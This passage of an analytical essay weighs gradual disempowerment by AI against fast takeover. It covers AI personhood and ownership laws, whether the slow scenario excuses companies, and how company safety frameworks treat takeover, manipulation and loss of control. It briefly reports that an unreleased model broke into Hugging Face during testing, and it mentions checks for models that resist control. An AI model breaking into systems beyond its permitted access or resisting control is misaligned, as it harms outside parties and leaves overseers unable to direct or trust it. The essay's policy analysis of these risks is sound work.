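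This objection is convincing against a body that builds or licenses everyone's AI, but much less so against slowing down in general. Two countries could agree to limit their largest training runs and inspect each other's data centres without creating an authority above them both. Getting them to agree is harder. When a commenter on Greenblatt's post asked why neither camp had considered banning certain kinds of AI, someone replied that governments could use force to uphold a ban but might have no reason to accept one, and guessed that the best way around this would involve AI that helps people coordinate.

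Drago and Laine expect governments to centralize AI if it causes a catastrophe, because emergencies have often led governments to take new powers and keep them. Their first recommendation is therefore to prevent catastrophes with technology, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. The recommendation also covers alignment and AI control research, Greenblatt's field. If Drago and Laine are right, work on preventing a takeover also protects people from the concentration of power that a failed takeover might provoke.

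### Laws against AI ownership

Drago and Laine want to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and serving as senior executives, before companies are tempted to give AI these roles. Some legislators have already begun to limit AI's legal status. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI consciousness or legal personhood or contain related provisions. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a definition of legal personhood that explicitly excludes AI.

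House Bill 469, now before the Ohio Legislature, comes much closer to what Drago and Laine want. It would stop AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts, and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. But Trau (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules by its December deadline.

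The sponsors of these bills mostly have other motives, such as religious belief and keeping humans accountable for harm. The laws could still help keep wealth under human ownership, but they wouldn't stop people from giving up control in practice. A human director could approve everything an AI recommended and still comply fully with Ohio's bill. Such a law also wouldn't do much against a takeover, since an AI ready to seize power wouldn't need legal title to anything.

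Denying AI every right could even make alignment harder. Clark also describes a paper by researchers in Hong Kong and Houston who argue that limited legal rights, somewhat like those of corporations, could improve both the economy and alignment. An AI that can gain from cooperating may have less reason to rebel. But if it can keep what it earns, it could also accumulate the independent wealth that Kulveit and colleagues fear, so the two aims conflict directly here.

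The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes the state laws and bills because none expires or requires a scientific review. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and the article suggests that the state could have made it lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Ten years may be too long for a ban on AI property if AI changes as fast as recent forecasts suggest. A shorter term would let legislators reconsider the ban sooner, but it would also give companies more chances to lobby for AI-owned businesses.

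## Does the gradual story give AI companies and governments an excuse?

Many measures that help against both AI takeover and gradual disempowerment, such as audits and transparency rules, let AI companies keep building while they comply. This raises a different worry about gradual disempowerment, that a slow danger with no culprit may suit both these companies and the officials responsible for regulating them.

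If nobody is about to seize power, a government can respond with monitoring, dialogue and an expert commission instead of halting AI development. If the cause is competition among everyone, a company can argue that its customers, rivals and voters are as responsible as it is. It can also truthfully report that its AI follows every instruction and passes every safety test, even while its customers lay off the last employees who understood the work.

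Companies have used shared responsibility in this way before. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP ran advertisements encouraging people to calculate their own carbon footprints, which drew attention away from oil producers and toward drivers and householders.

The worry about AI is still informal, and no researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigner for a pause or other named critic seems to have published the whole argument. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* came close to making one part of it. They agreed with Kulveit but expected the word "gradual" to make most readers think of many decades, though the process could be much faster. A minister who thought it would take decades could leave the problem to a successor.

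### Do people who fear the slow danger ask for less?

If the gradual story worked as an excuse, people who believe it would tend to ask for weaker measures, but Krueger, who helped write the original paper, asks for very strong ones. He founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and in *AI is not inevitable* he proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. His reasons include total unemployment, extreme concentration of power and the end of human culture as we know it, as well as extinction. He helped set up a British government institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he has since called many of the methods "silly" and wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do.

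However, Krueger may want a halt mainly because of the fast danger. The title of Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, puts preventing extinction ahead of every other kind of resilience. So his example shows that someone can take gradual disempowerment seriously without being lenient with AI companies, but it doesn't show that the slow danger alone would lead him to demand a halt.

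A report from July 2026 relies more on slow dangers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of one year. Its reasons include loss of control, but also concentrated power, massive job losses and too little time for governments to make policy.

MIRI's case for a halt rests on dangers other than gradual disempowerment. In *The Problem*, its researchers call human extinction the default outcome unless governments stop development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues justify their proposed treaty by the risks of misaligned superintelligence, instability between countries and misuse. The treaty would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so a bank could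 keep replacing its loan officers with the AI it already had. Someone who feared only gradual disempowerment might reasonably want a different policy, and that wouldn't make their concern an excuse.

Two commenters on *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post by one of the paper's authors, disagreed about whether to slow down. One used to judge measures by whether they slowed the AI race, but now expects the race to be fast whatever anyone does and judges measures only by whether they spread power. The other hoped for a long pause in which people could make moral and philosophical progress. The first commenter stopped pressing for a slowdown, as people who worry about the gradual story would predict. But AI companies would be unlikely to find this commenter's views convenient, since the commenter also wouldn't mind if someone stole a model's weights.

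Belief in the fast danger doesn't make companies stop either. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* records a June 2026 dispute about an interview with Anthropic co-founder Clark. When Anderson Cooper asked whether the industry should slow down or pause, Clark began by saying that Anthropic would keep building the technology. A participant objected that the quotation left out a later part of the answer, about taking a foot off the accelerator. On either reading, Anthropic was warning about loss of control and still building. A company can use the fast danger as an excuse too, by arguing that it has to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

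### Kulveit's opposite charge

Kulveit thinks that companies and safety researchers have reasons to avoid the subject of gradual disempowerment, not to use it as an excuse. An AI company that plans to solve technical alignment and then enjoy the benefits doesn't want to hear that solving alignment might not be enough. Outside the companies, he argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, people have built careers, funding and professional networks around particular ways of thinking about AI risk, and gradual disempowerment calls for expertise that many of them lack. He also guesses that fewer than ten economists take it seriously, partly because it is hard to persuade funders to support a project that crosses so many disciplines.

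Kulveit's main example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about how AI could improve the world. He finds it detailed about medicine but vague about who would look after people once nobody needed their work. He sarcastically summarizes it as saying that AI prevents Alzheimer's and cures most genetic disease, and then people need to have "some conversation" because the human economy is obsolete.

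Amodei's essay may be vague because he had an incentive to avoid the subject, but there are other possible explanations. He trained as a biophysicist, so he had more to say about disease than about political institutions. One commenter also doubted that anyone could do better. They couldn't think of a large social change that had happened according to plan, and suspected that Karl Marx wouldn't have been very happy with the Soviet Union. If they are right, a detailed plan for society after human labour would have been no more reliable than Amodei's essay.

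Other commenters objected to Kulveit's guesses about motives. One said most people hear a short summary of the argument and think it's wrong. This commenter had stopped reading after the executive summary, partly because they expected faster takeoff and more concentrated power. Another said that evaluating this kind of work takes a lot of time and most grand theories about AI are bad, so busy people dismiss them quickly. This second commenter predicted that making the arguments 50% better would win over few readers, but a recommendation from someone prestigious would win over many.

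Kulveit answered that most people ignore most arguments anyway, and that he was describing how people respond when they do engage. This is a good defence of his point about shell games, which anyone can check by reading the replies. It is a weaker defence of his point about careers, because a reply that serves someone's career looks much like a sincere one.

Career pressure has kept AI researchers quiet in the past. Krueger told Canadian MPs that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Takeover-focused researchers now study that danger openly, so such pressure can fade. It could be holding back work on gradual disempowerment today, but it would not be unique to that subject.

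Neither charge is evidence about whether gradual disempowerment will happen. BP's preference for talking about its customers' emissions didn't make climate change less real, and Greenblatt's work on AI control doesn't weaken his argument about selfish shareholders. The charges matter only for predicting what companies and governments will do about the danger.

Some people at AI companies discuss the scenario a good deal, though they should say little about it if Kulveit is right. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* cites a friend of its author who said the gradual disempowerment paper was the most discussed one at Google DeepMind in the year after it came out, but warns that the friend's impression might not be representative. Two Anthropic researchers also worked with two of the paper's authors on the study of disempowering conversations with Claude. But a company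 can let its staff discuss a danger freely and still leave it out of its rules for releasing models.

### What do the companies' safety rules cover?

If Kulveit's charge is right, these rules will set thresholds for abilities that could help AI take over, but none for a gradual loss of influence. If companies were using gradual disempowerment as an excuse, we would expect them to mention it often and offer monitoring or dialogue instead of firm limits.

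OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind has a similar set of rules, summarized in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

| Rules | Abilities related to takeover | Manipulation | Gradual loss of influence |
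|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thresholds for cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Removed in 2025 | No threshold |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Three tiers each for cyberattacks and loss of control | Covered, mostly by monitoring after release | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind's rules, as Flynn and colleagues summarize them | Threshold for speeding up AI research, with checks for models that resist control | Threshold | None mentioned |

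The pattern fits Kulveit's prediction much better than the idea of an excuse, since companies can hardly use a danger as an excuse if their rules never mention it. But it doesn't confirm his explanation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment could meet the last condition, because the loss is lasting by definition. It is less likely to count as measurable, because testing a model can show whether it is able to break into a well-defended computer but not whether a tax office could still manage without it.

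OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the scenario that worries Kulveit, people might be able to do all three with every model and still lose their influence. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy the law, so this scenario may be missing as much because legislators didn't ask for it as because the company would rather not discuss it.

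The difficulty of measuring gradual disempowerment doesn't completely excuse the companies. The study of Claude conversations counted how often Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, so a company could set a limit on that figure and delay any model that exceeded it. This limit would cover only a small part of the problem.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the closest example of a company setting a danger aside on the grounds that society has to address it. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped evaluating models' persuasive abilities under its *Preparedness Framework*, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, as Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI explained that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and kept studying persuasion,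 but persuasive ability could no longer delay a release under the framework.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for OpenAI to remove persuasion from the list of risks that could hold up a product, which is that a listed harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepts that a company can leave out harms that people can deal with once they begin, but he thinks persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo after it starts. His complaint resembles the worry about excuses, because OpenAI took persuasion off the list by calling it a societal problem. However, OpenAI did this without mentioning gradual disempowerment, so it didn't need the slow scenario as an excuse.

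Including a risk on that list can be expensive for a company. The *Preparedness Framework* tells OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The company also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which took about 20% extra computing power. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had learned instead that Astra was making ministries dependent on it, the framework would not have required a pause.

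Astra also shows that companies judge their own systems when the danger is fast. OpenAI writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, and its leaders can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Constantin reports that during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then announced that it was rewriting the framework.

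### Have officials used the slow scenario?

We don't know whether officials have used gradual disempowerment to argue against strict rules. It would be some evidence if a minister opposed licensing powerful models on the grounds that the real danger was society's growing dependence on AI, which no licence could prevent. An inquiry into AI and jobs would not be evidence, because a government can hold one and still regulate AI companies. Even a minister who made the argument against licensing might sincerely believe it. We could tell more from whether the same government did anything about the dependence, such as requiring its departments to keep enough skilled staff to work without AI.
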